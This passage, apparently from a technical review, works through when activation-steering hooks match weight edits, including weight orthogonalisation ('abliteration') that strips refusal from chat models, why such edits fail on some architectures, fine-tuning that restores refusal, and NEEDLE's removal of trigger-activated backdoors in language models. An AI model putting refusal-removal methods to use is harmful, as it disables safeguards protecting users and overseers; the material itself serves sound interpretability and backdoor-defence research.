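| After the hook | (3.84, −2.88) | – |

Both routes end at (3.84, −2.88), which has a component of zero.

If we leave the embedding unedited, the premise fails. The block receives (5, 0), so $t$ is 5. A hook after the block turns (15, 5) into (7.2, −5.4), but editing only the block's weights gives (9, −3), which still has a component of 3 along the direction. That component came from the embedding.

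### Hooks at a single layer

The second calculation is a small version of ablation at one layer. Halfway up Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the residual stream is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of 32 blocks, an attention block and an MLP block from each of the first 16 layers. A hook there removes the component along the chosen direction from the whole sum. Orthogonalising the output matrix just below the hook removes that component only from what that block writes. Earlier contributions to the component still arrive through the skip connection, which carries the old activation past the block.

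Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS* that the skip connection has no weight matrix to absorb the edit. Orthogonalising all the earlier matrices would remove the component at the hooked layer, but also at every earlier layer, where the hooked model still has it.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses an extreme case to show the difference between editing an MLP's output and editing after the skip connection. If the MLP's output matrix is all zeros, its output is zero for every input, so an edit that depends only on that output must be the same for every input. An edit made after the skip connection can still depend on the full activation.

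Editing one matrix is exactly equivalent to applying a hook to that block's output before it is added to the residual stream. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a similar identity for edits to the input side of an attention head's output matrix. Removing one input direction subtracts a fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on the input, from the head's output. This also changes the contributions of later components that read that output, such as the MLP in the same layer.

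### Partial edits and changing directions

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the embedding, attention output and MLP output matrices of five chat models. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B they removed only a fraction $a$ of the direction, with a different fraction at each layer:

$$W' = W - a\,uu^\top W$$

This edit differs from a hook that removes the fraction $a$ of the stream's component after the embedding and after every block. Suppose the embedding and two blocks each write a fixed 4 units along the direction. Halving each contribution in the weights leaves 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 units. A hook that halves the running total gives 2, then 3, then 3.5, because it shrinks the earlier contributions again each time.

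Amplification adds $a\,uu^\top W$ instead, and Glass and colleagues describe it as matching a hook that amplifies the activation. It does match a hook on each block's output, but the amplification from a hook on the residual stream would compound in the same way.

The proof for full ablation avoids this problem because every hook ablates the same direction, and ablating it twice does the same as ablating it once. A later hook therefore leaves an already ablated activation unchanged. If the direction changes between layers, an activation with no component along the first direction may still have one along the second. Applying the same LEACE map twice also does the same as applying it once, but fitting a separate map at each layer breaks the proof's assumption that every hook makes the same edit.

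A weight edit can work well without being equivalent to a hook. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the partial edit reduced refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 12%.

### Embeddings that serve twice

After the last layer, a model scores each possible next token by comparing the final activation with that token's vector. *Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's first Gemma models, explains that those models also use these vectors as input embeddings. In these models, orthogonalising the input embeddings therefore also changes the output step, whereas a hook on the stream does not change the vectors used there.

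Dang and Ngo give the formula for this step. For an activation $h$ and a token with the vector $e$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^\top G h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root-mean-square of the entries of $h$, and the diagonal matrix $G$ holds the gains, one learned scaling factor for each entry. Replacing $e$ by its orthogonalised version changes the score by

$$-\frac{(u^\top e)(u^\top G h)}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

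Ablation has already made $u^\top h$ zero. If all the gains are equal, $u^\top G h$ is also zero, and sharing the embeddings does no harm. Unequal gains can reintroduce a component along $u$. For example, the activation (4, −3) has no component along $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), but gains of 1 and 2 turn it into (4, −6), which has a component of −2.4. With the edited weights, a token whose vector has a component of 1.4 along $u$ scores 0.95 higher than it would with the hook.

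In real models, gains vary within a normalisation layer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) counted equal gains in five models. In Llama-3.2-1B, at most 345 of the 2,048 gains in any one layer had the same value. None of the five was a Gemma model, but equal gains in a Gemma model would be surprising.

Arditi and colleagues studied two of the first Gemma models, and their equivalence holds for these only if the output vectors keep their original values. Storing a separate copy of those vectors would restore the equivalence but add about 525 million numbers to the 2B model.

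### A scale between the block and the stream

The proof assumes that $Wt$ goes straight into the stream, but in some newer models it passes through a normalisation layer first. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as such models ("abliteration" is a popular name for weight orthogonalisation aimed at refusal). *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement. The first Gemma models normalise only the input to each block.

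If $x = W't$ is the orthogonalised output, the component that reaches the stream is

$$\frac{(\gamma \odot u)^\top x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where $\gamma$ holds the gains and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. (Gemma 2 stores each gain as its difference from 1, so *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes the factor as $1 + \gamma$.) The earlier example applies here too. An orthogonalised output of (4, −3) has a component of zero, and gains of 1 and 2 bring the direction back.

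*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* concludes that such edits are incomplete on four of the eight models in its main study. An edit may therefore seem to work less well on one model than on another only because the first model's architecture has undone part of it.

Equal gains would stop the direction from returning, but the hook and the weight edit would still give different results, because normalisation scales every output to a standard length. In the two-dimensional example, the block wrote (1.6, 0.8), which is 1.79 units long, and orthogonalising left (0.64, −0.48), which is 0.8 units long. A hook removes the direction after the scaling, which leaves about 45% of the standard length. Edited weights remove it before the scaling, so normalisation brings the remainder up to the full length, 2.24 times as long as with the hook. If only a tenth of the output's length lay along the direction,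 the difference would be 0.5%.

### Models with several experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) separately orthogonalised every expert's matrix in one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, against the same direction.

This keeps the equivalence, because the layer's output is a weighted sum of what the chosen experts write. With $g_i$ as the weight on expert $i$,

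$$(I - uu^\top)\sum_i g_i W_i t_i = \sum_i g_i \,(I - uu^\top)W_i\, t_i$$

If the weight edit leaves out one expert, it no longer matches the intervention exactly on tokens that use that expert. If that expert writes 5 units along the direction and has a routing weight of 0.3, it adds 1.5 units back to the residual stream. A short test can miss this error if none of its tokens are routed to that expert.

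### Can the weights hold a constant offset?

Arditi and colleagues say that adding a vector at the start of a layer is the same as adding it to the bias of the previous layer's MLP. Glass and colleagues say that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". The two statements are compatible if Glass and colleagues use "weights" to mean only matrices, excluding biases.

Changing a weight matrix can't, by itself, add a constant nonzero vector $c\,u$ to the matrix's output. We would need $W't = Wt + c\,u$ for every input $t$, but when $t = 0$ this becomes $0 = c\,u$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes how adding a rank-one matrix $u a^\top$ to $W$ adds the direction $u$ with a strength of $a^\top t$, which depends on the input. This would approximate adding a constant only if $a^\top t$ were nearly the same for every input.

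With a bias, there is no difficulty:

$$v_{\text{pre}} + Wt + (b + c\,u) = v + c\,u$$

An addition contributes the same vector whatever the skip connection carries, so we can fold it into the weights if the architecture has a bias or can be given one. GPT-2 has a bias in each MLP's output. Llama models don't, so we would have to add one, and the software that runs the model would have to support it.

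In Gemma 2, a new bias also has to come after the block's output normalisation. The normalisation divides by a different number for each token, so a bias placed before it would not add a constant offset.

Attention offers another place for a constant. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, with weights that add up to 1. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows that adding the same vector $s$ to every value adds a term to the output that doesn't depend on the attention pattern:

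$$\sum_j A_{ij}(\mathrm{val}_j + s) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathrm{val}_j + s$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. A model with a bias on its values can therefore add a constant vector to the stream even if its output matrices have no bias. But that vector has to pass through the attention output matrix, and in models where several heads share one set of values, the vectors that can be added this way cover only part of the activation space.

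To add $c\,u$ before the first layer, we can add it to every vector in the embedding matrix. This needs no bias, since each token uses exactly one of those vectors.

### Clamping to a value other than zero

We can also clamp the component at $k$ throughout the model by orthogonalising every matrix and bias as before, then adding $k\,u$ to each token's embedding. Every token then starts with a component of $k$, and no later block can change it. This method is derived from the same algebra rather than taken from a published experiment.

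The proof needs only a small change. The premise is now that the incoming activation has a component of $k$, so removing its projection and adding $k\,u$ gives $v_{\text{pre}}$ back. A clamping hook after the block therefore produces

$$(I - uu^\top)(v_{\text{pre}} + Wt + b) + k\,u = v_{\text{pre}} + W't + b'$$

In the two-dimensional example with $k = 2$, the embedding becomes (4.4, −0.8), so $t$ is 3.6. The edited block writes 3.6 times (0.8, −0.6), and adding this to the embedding gives (7.28, −2.96). With the original block and a hook, the sum is (11.6, 2.8), whose component along the direction is 9.2. The hook lowers that component to 2, which also gives (7.28, −2.96).

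The same construction works for ACE at a fixed strength if the target is the same at every layer. The target usually changes from layer to layer, though, because it depends on the reference mean's component along the direction. If the model has output biases, we can match these changes by adding the difference between one target and the next to the bias in between. But this still clamps every layer, so it can't reproduce ACE as Marshall and colleagues used it, at one layer near the middle.

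Shared embeddings cause more trouble for a clamp than for ablation. Adding $k\,u$ to every output vector raises all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Removing the vectors' projections onto $u$ does change the probabilities, even if all the gains are equal, because the final activation now has a component of $k$ along $u$, so each score shifts by an amount that depends on the projection removed.

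### Folding in a more general affine edit

Zhu and Khalili extend this approach from single directions to any affine map $Mx + d$. If a linear layer computes $x = Wt + b$ and we want to edit $x$, the new matrix and bias are

$$W_{\text{new}} = MW, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = Mb + d$$

If we want to edit the input to a linear layer instead, they are

$$W_{\text{new}} = WM, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b + Wd$$

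Both formulas are exact, but the offset still needs a bias term. They also apply to the maps that Gaintseva and colleagues use to steer the outputs of self-attention layers rather than the residual stream.

WAQS, the method of Zhu and Khalili, uses these formulas for an edit that adapts to the input. It starts with a probe, a function $f$ that scores how strongly an activation shows a concept. Moving the activation along the probe's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, strengthens the concept. A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so it gives ordinary additive steering. WAQS uses a quadratic probe, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix and $w$ a vector:

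$$f(x) = x^\top Q x + w^\top x + b, \qquad x + \alpha\nabla f(x) = (I + 2\alpha Q)\,x + \alpha w$$

The push now depends on the activation, but the edit is still affine, so it folds into a linear layer.

Zhu and Khalili prove that a gradient step on a smooth probe is affine only if the probe is a polynomial of degree at most two. An affine step requires an affine gradient, so the probe's second derivatives must be constant, and only these polynomials have constant second derivatives. For any other smooth probe, the gradient has to be computed while the model runs.

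All four forms of editing fit this scheme. A gradient step on the probe $u^\top x$ with strength $c$ is additive steering. A gradient step on $-\tfrac{1}{2}(u^\top x - k)^2$ with strength 1 clamps the component along $u$ to $k$, which covers ablation and ACE.

Some edits can be written into the weights even though no quadratic probe produces them. LEACE is affine, so it folds into a linear layer, but its oblique projection generally isn't symmetric, while the matrix $I + 2\alpha Q$ from a quadratic probe always is.

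### How well WAQS steers

Zhu and Khalili compared rank-one quadratic probes against constant vectors on TruthfulQA. The second column is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, and the third is the model's accuracy when it has to choose the one true answer.

| Model and method | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice | Loss on other text | KL divergence |
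|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, quadratic probe | 20.4 | 35.4 | 2.41 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2-7B, linear probe | 13.3 | 33.8 | 2.13 | 0.005 |
| Llama-2-7B, difference in means | 18.8 | 33.8 | 2.17 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-3-12B, quadratic probe | 20.7 | 51.4 | 2.97 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-3-12B, linear probe | 16.0 | 48.8 | 2.98 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-3-12B, difference in means | 16.4 | 50.7 | 3.03 | 0.111 |

The quadratic probe gave the most truthful and informative answers on both models, but on Llama-2-7B it had a clearly higher loss than either constant vector. Zhu and Khalili chose each method's strength by its multiple-choice accuracy, so the methods were not compared at equal effect. The multiple-choice gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 5.3 points for the quadratic probe on Gemma.

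Replacing the quadratic probe's push with its average over the training activations, so that it no longer adapts to the input, lowered the combined score on Llama-2-7B from 20.4 to 13.5, about the same as the linear probe's. This is good evidence that the quadratic probe's advantage comes from that adaptation. Still, a constant push along the difference in means scored 18.8, so a better constant direction closes about three quarters of the gap between the linear and quadratic probes.

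In the refusal experiments, the aim was to make Llama-2-7B resist jailbreaks. Three attacks succeeded 9%, 4% and 1% of the time with the quadratic probe, and 10%, 7.8% and 1% with the difference in means. Zhu and Khalili write that the quadratic probe had the lowest rate on all three, but in their results spherical steering reduced the first attack's rate to zero. Spherical steering also lowered the GSM8K score by about three points, while the other two methods scored almost the same.

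The quadratic probe's clearest gain was on sycophancy, where it lowered the probability measure for sycophantic answers by 0.078, compared with 0.040 for adding a difference in means. The methods had similar results on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

### Edits that need a hook

An edit can be folded into a linear layer only if it is affine. One-sided clamps aren't affine, because they act differently on either side of their threshold.

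For the same reason, edits that depend on a classifier cannot be written into the weights exactly. These include the selective addition of Singh and colleagues and the conditional clamp that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The same is true of clamping an SAE feature, because the encoder sets weak readings to zero.

Adding extra MLP units to a model would generally only approximate a cap. The units are nonlinear, as a cap requires, but they usually read a normalised activation, in which a threshold on the original component no longer corresponds to a fixed number. We would have to test the approximation as a new edit.

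Interventions on selected tokens also need a hook, because the weights are the same at every position. A weight edit can't limit an intervention to four tokens of a prompt, as Bao and colleagues did, or change its strength partway through a reply.

A hook that edits along a single direction needn't be slow. Ablating or clamping this way takes about 8,000 multiplications per token and layer for an activation with 4,096 entries. Zhu and Khalili note that a full matrix edit to the residual stream takes a number of multiplications proportional to the square of the activation's length, which is about 17 million for the same activation.

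## What changes in practice when the edit moves into the weights?

A hook and an exactly equivalent weight edit produce the same text, so the choice between them depends on how people run, share and retrain the model. A hook suits a server that handles many kinds of request, because it can steer one user's request strongly and leave another's unchanged. A weight edit affects every request, so offering both a steered and an unsteered version means keeping two models in memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the second copy takes another 14 gigabytes.

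The weight edit adds no runtime overhead and a simple hook adds very little, so compatibility with inference software is usually the bigger concern. Fast inference software is built to run the same fixed sequence of operations every time, and a hook interrupts that sequence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) cite this as a drawback of hooks in *Steer2Edit*, though they accept that engineers can work around it.

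A weight edit is harder to undo than a hook. Full orthogonalisation deletes the row $u^\top W$, which nobody can recover from the edited matrix alone. Saving that row for each matrix is enough to restore the original, since $W = W' + u(u^\top W)$. A partial edit is easier to undo because it leaves a scaled-down copy of the row, which anyone who knows the direction and the fraction removed can scale back up, apart from rounding.

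A weight edit is also copied along with the model. Anyone who downloads the file gets the steered behaviour with ordinary software, whereas a hook is separate code that the recipient can leave out. However, the recipient may not know about the edit, and Sun and colleagues warn that edited models may circulate without a clear record of where they came from.

### Editing selected components

Instead of orthogonalising every matrix, Sun and colleagues use the steering vector to decide which parts of the model to edit. They treat the output matrix of each attention head, and the output column of each MLP neuron, as a separate component $W$. Each one gets the update

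$$\Delta W = \lambda\, u\, k^\top, \qquad k = \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}$$

Here $u$ is the difference-in-means direction at the output of the block that contains the component. Substituting $k$ into the first formula gives $\Delta W = \frac{\lambda}{\|W^\top u\|}\,uu^\top W$, so the update rescales the component's existing output along $u$. It has the same form as the partial edits and amplifications of Glass and colleagues, but with a separate strength for each component.

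In the earlier two-dimensional example, the block wrote (2, 1) for each unit of input. That output has a component of 2 along (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 1$ the block writes (2.6, 1.8), which has a component of 3. With $\lambda = -2$ it writes (0.8, −0.6), the same output as after full orthogonalisation.

The strength depends on $g$, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's average output:

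$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\; 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the size of the edits and how many components stay unedited. If $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, components with $g$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.35 get strengths of 0, 1 and −0.5. The rule amplifies components that usually write towards the behaviour, weakens those that usually write against it, and leaves those with little connection to it unedited.

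Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on resisting jailbreaks, answering truthfully and shortening written reasoning, with two models for each. They measured utility as average accuracy on unrelated tasks. They report that, at equal utility, it beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length.

The table gives their safety results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. ITI and AUSteer are hook-based methods that also select components, such as individual attention heads.

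| Method | Harmful requests refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit has the best trade-off here, but it still lowers utility by 7.5 points. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, utility fell further, from 52% to 36%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 67% to 97%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Steer2Edit and a moderate additive hook both lowered utility only slightly, from 76.6% to 76.0%, but Steer2Edit raised refusals to 98% and the hook to 85%.

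These gains must come from which components the method edits, how strongly it edits each one, or how the change it makes varies with the input. Moving the edit into the weights can't explain them, because hooks that rescaled the same components' outputs by the same amounts would give the same results. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with ITI and AUSteer doesn't hold the selection of components fixed.

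In the ablation experiments, replacing $k$ with the component's average input left Llama-2-7B-Chat refusing about as many harmful requests (87.9%), but lowered utility from 28.0% to 21.8%. When $\alpha$ was set to 0, which edits every component, the model refused almost nothing and utility fell to 6.3%. This suggests that selecting components matters, but the larger size of the edit may partly explain the collapse, because at the same $\rho$, setting $\alpha$ to 0 also strengthens the edit to every component with $|g|$ below $\rho$. In Gemma-2-2B, editing every component worked about as well for truthfulness as editing a selection.

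The truthfulness scores also need careful reading, because a broken model can evidently pass the test more than half the time. Editing every component of Llama-3-8B left it with 0% on all three utility tests, yet it scored 58% on truthfulness, compared with 53% for Steer2Edit. The truthfulness test only checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one.

### Can an activation shift imitate a weight update?

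We can also ask how much of a weight update an activation edit can reproduce. Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations to the original activation reproduces the fine-tuned one exactly. But this difference varies with the input, so the question is how closely a simpler shift can approximate it.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares the two for small changes. The MLP in most current models computes

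$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. Changing the three matrices slightly alters the output by $(\Delta W_d)m$, plus terms that contain $(\Delta W_g)h$ and $(\Delta W_u)h$. Shifting the input by $\Delta h$ gives the same terms with $W_g\Delta h$ and $W_u\Delta h$ in their place, but nothing that corresponds to $(\Delta W_d)m$. A shift after the MLP can supply that missing part. Even the other terms match only if a single $\Delta h$ satisfies $W_g\Delta h = (\Delta W_g)h$ and $W_u\Delta h = (\Delta W_u)h$ together. Usually none does, because $m$ has more entries than $h$.

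The paper recommends making the shift later still, after the skip connection, where it can also correct for changes in attention. One of its theorems gives the smallest relative error with which a linear shift there can imitate a linear shift of the MLP's output:

$$\text{relative error} = \sum_i w_i \sin^2\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The angles $\theta_i$ measure how differently the two sets of activations vary across examples. If every angle is 0°, the imitation is perfect. If every angle is 30°, the squared error is a quarter of the squared size of the shift being imitated. If every angle is 90°, the best linear shift is no better than no shift at all.

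In the experiments, trained shifts of this kind came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. These shifts depend on the input, so the result is only weak evidence about how well adding a fixed vector would work.

A linear shift after the skip connection also can't do everything a weight update can. Suppose an activation $x$ has a single entry and the MLP adds $F(x)$ to it. One input has $x = 3$ and $F(x) = 1$, and another has $x = 1$ and $F(x) = 3$. A later edit receives 4 in both cases, so it must produce the same output for both, whereas doubling the MLP's output weights gives 5 and 7. With thousands of entries the two parts are often separable, but the paper reports that training both kinds of edit together gained up to 3.8% over either alone.

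Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, tried to compress a weight update into a constant vector. They trained a small weight update for each of three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. If $s$ scales the update, the activation at a chosen layer is approximately

$$h(s) \approx h(0) + s\,h'(0)$$

so the derivative $h'(0)$ acts as a steering vector. The error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Cs^2$, where $C$ bounds the curvature, which is how quickly the derivative changes with $s$. Halving the strength therefore cuts the bound to a quarter.

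The derivative also differs between prompts, so averaging it over many prompts adds a second error. Kunda and colleagues bound the mean square of this error by $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between any two input activations and $Q$ limits how fast the derivative can change between activations. Both bounds apply to activations at one layer, so they don't guarantee that the steered model produces the same text as the fine-tuned one.

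They measured how often the replies showed the requested styles, alone and in combination, and averaged the results over three models.

| Method | Layers changed | Requested style present |
|---|---|---|
| Combined weight updates | all | 79.9% |
| First-order steering | one | 46.4% |
| Best other steering method | one | 30.3% |
| Adding the difference in means | one | 27.4% |

Some of the 33.5-point gap between the first two rows comes from the number of layers, so the approximation doesn't account for all of it. The lead over other steering methods was 39 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but less than 1 point in Gemma-4-E2B. Reducing the curvature before taking the derivative added 9 points in the Qwen model and almost nothing in the Gemma model. These scores cover only the target styles, so we can't use them to compare the methods' side effects.

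### When the behaviour returns but the edit remains

People often fine-tune a model after downloading it, and this can undo the effect of a weight edit. Glass and colleagues edited five chat models to suppress refusal and, separately, to amplify a direction for brief replies. They then trained the edited models in two ordinary ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 262,144 example answers, and the researchers estimate that about 0.1% of these were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewarded replies that a separate model scored highly.

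The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Original, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 99 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 99 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 96 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 98 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 79 | 10 |

On average, SFT removed 69% of the edit's effect and RLHF removed 2%. Glass and colleagues caution against attributing this gap to the training methods themselves, because the data and settings also differed. For example, the learning rate for RLHF was ten times lower.

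They describe the reversal in SOLAR as complete because its refusal rate returned to slightly above the original 60%. But the same training raised the unedited SOLAR model's rate to 79%, so the edit still lowered refusals by 17 points. Across the five models, the edited versions had a refusal rate 33 points lower than unedited models with the same training.

The brevity edit survived further training better than the refusal edit, perhaps because the SFT data contained little that directly opposed brevity. The edit cut the average reply from 108 tokens to 61, and replies averaged 69 tokens after SFT and 59 after RLHF. The three Llama models stayed brief after SFT, but SOLAR's replies returned to their original length.

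To find out whether training had simply reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues compared the change made by the edit, $E$, with the change made by later training, $U$. Treating each matrix as one long vector, they calculated

$$\text{share reversed} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

This measure is 100% if training exactly cancels the edit and 0% if training changes the weights only at right angles to the edit. Over 20 runs, the average was 0.09% and the highest was 0.79%, even though many of the models had started refusing again.

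Training changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one. The row $u^\top W$ determines which inputs make a block write along the direction. After training, this row hardly resembled the original (an average cosine of 0.07 in the six runs with full ablation). The blocks could again write slightly along the direction, but in response to different inputs.

A model can also recover a behaviour without using the old direction. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the components along two directions add up to at least 4. They start at 5 and 1, and ablating the first leaves 0 and 1, so the model complies. If training then raises the second component to 5, the refusal returns even though the edit is intact. The second component could also stay at 1 while later layers become more sensitive to it. Glass and colleagues measured only the attention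 and MLP output matrices, and they didn't identify which of these changes occurred. Ablating the old direction again would be a useful test, because it should have little effect if the recovered behaviour no longer depends on it.

They recommend retesting the behaviour after any fine-tuning, and prefer hooks where possible because the developer can recalculate the direction. A hook that keeps the old direction lacks this advantage, since running it during training would expose the model to the same pressures as the equivalent weight edit. Fine-tuning the original model before editing it is probably safer, but someone who has only the edited weights can't do that.

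### Protecting a known behaviour

The methods so far limit side effects by making small edits or choosing where to make them. If we already know which behaviour is at risk, we can instead require the edit to preserve it. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) does this while removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns from tampered training data and shows only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Its method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

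They find the backdoor direction $b$ from the difference in mean activations with and without the trigger. Like Dang and Ngo, they subtract its projection onto the average ordinary activation. Orthogonalising the weights against $b$ removed the backdoor in one test but raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful replies by 14 percentage points, because $b$ overlapped with directions involved in refusal. A single refusal direction captured only part of the overlap. In Qwen3-4B, for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, $b$ had an average cosine of 0.29 with one refusal direction and 0.59 with a four-dimensional refusal subspace.

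If the columns of $R$ are four unit vectors at right angles that span this subspace, the protected edit is

$$W' = W - \frac{q\,(b^\top W)}{\|q\|^2}, \qquad q = b - RR^\top b$$

The protected edit still removes the component along $b$, but it does so by moving the output along $q$, the part of $b$ outside the refusal subspace. Like LEACE, this is an oblique projection. Suppose $b$ is (0.6, 0.8), the only refusal direction is (1, 0), and a block writes (2, 1). Ordinary orthogonalisation gives (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. The protected edit gives (2, −1.5), which has no component along $b$ but still has a refusal component of 2.

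Protecting a subspace makes the edit larger. In this example the output moves by 2.5 instead of 2. In general, the movement grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between $b$ and the protected subspace. The movement is 24% larger when $c = 0.59$ and more than twice as large when $c = 0.9$.

Preserving these components in each matrix doesn't fully preserve them in the activations, because edits to early layers change the inputs to later ones. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the layers in order. After editing each one, they fit a small correction to the MLP weights that restores the refusal components without bringing back $b$. The table shows results for the insult backdoor in Gemma-3-4B.

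| Edit | Backdoor still works | Increase in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Four protected, no correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
| Four protected, with correction | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Protecting four directions instead of one made the biggest difference. The correction added less than a percentage point, or about seven of the 749 test prompts.

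Kim and colleagues used random-direction controls to check that the four directions influence refusal. With hooks at a middle layer, they ablated the directions on 128 harmful requests that the model had refused. Each control moved the activations equally far along a random direction outside the subspace. In Gemma, refusals fell from 95% to 18% with the real directions and to between 56% and 81% with the controls. In Qwen, they fell from 96% to 44% with the real directions and to between 73% and 81% with the controls. The refusal subspace clearly matters, but comparing only with the unedited model would have overstated its effect, since random movements of the same size also prevented many refusals.

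NEEDLE cut the average success rate of six backdoors per model from over 99% to 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. Benchmark scores fell by less than 1% on average. The KL divergence on ordinary prompts was 0.03 in Gemma and 0.11 in Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for four defences based on fine-tuning. Harmful replies rose by 4.0 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 in Qwen, where they dropped by 28.5 points for one backdoor but rose by an average of 1.2 for the other five.

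NEEDLE worked least well on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests. In Qwen, those backdoors still succeeded 11.5% or 15.5% of the time after the edit, depending on the trigger. Most of the direction the edit needs to remove lies inside the subspace it has to preserve to protect refusal in general, so it can remove only a small part of that direction.
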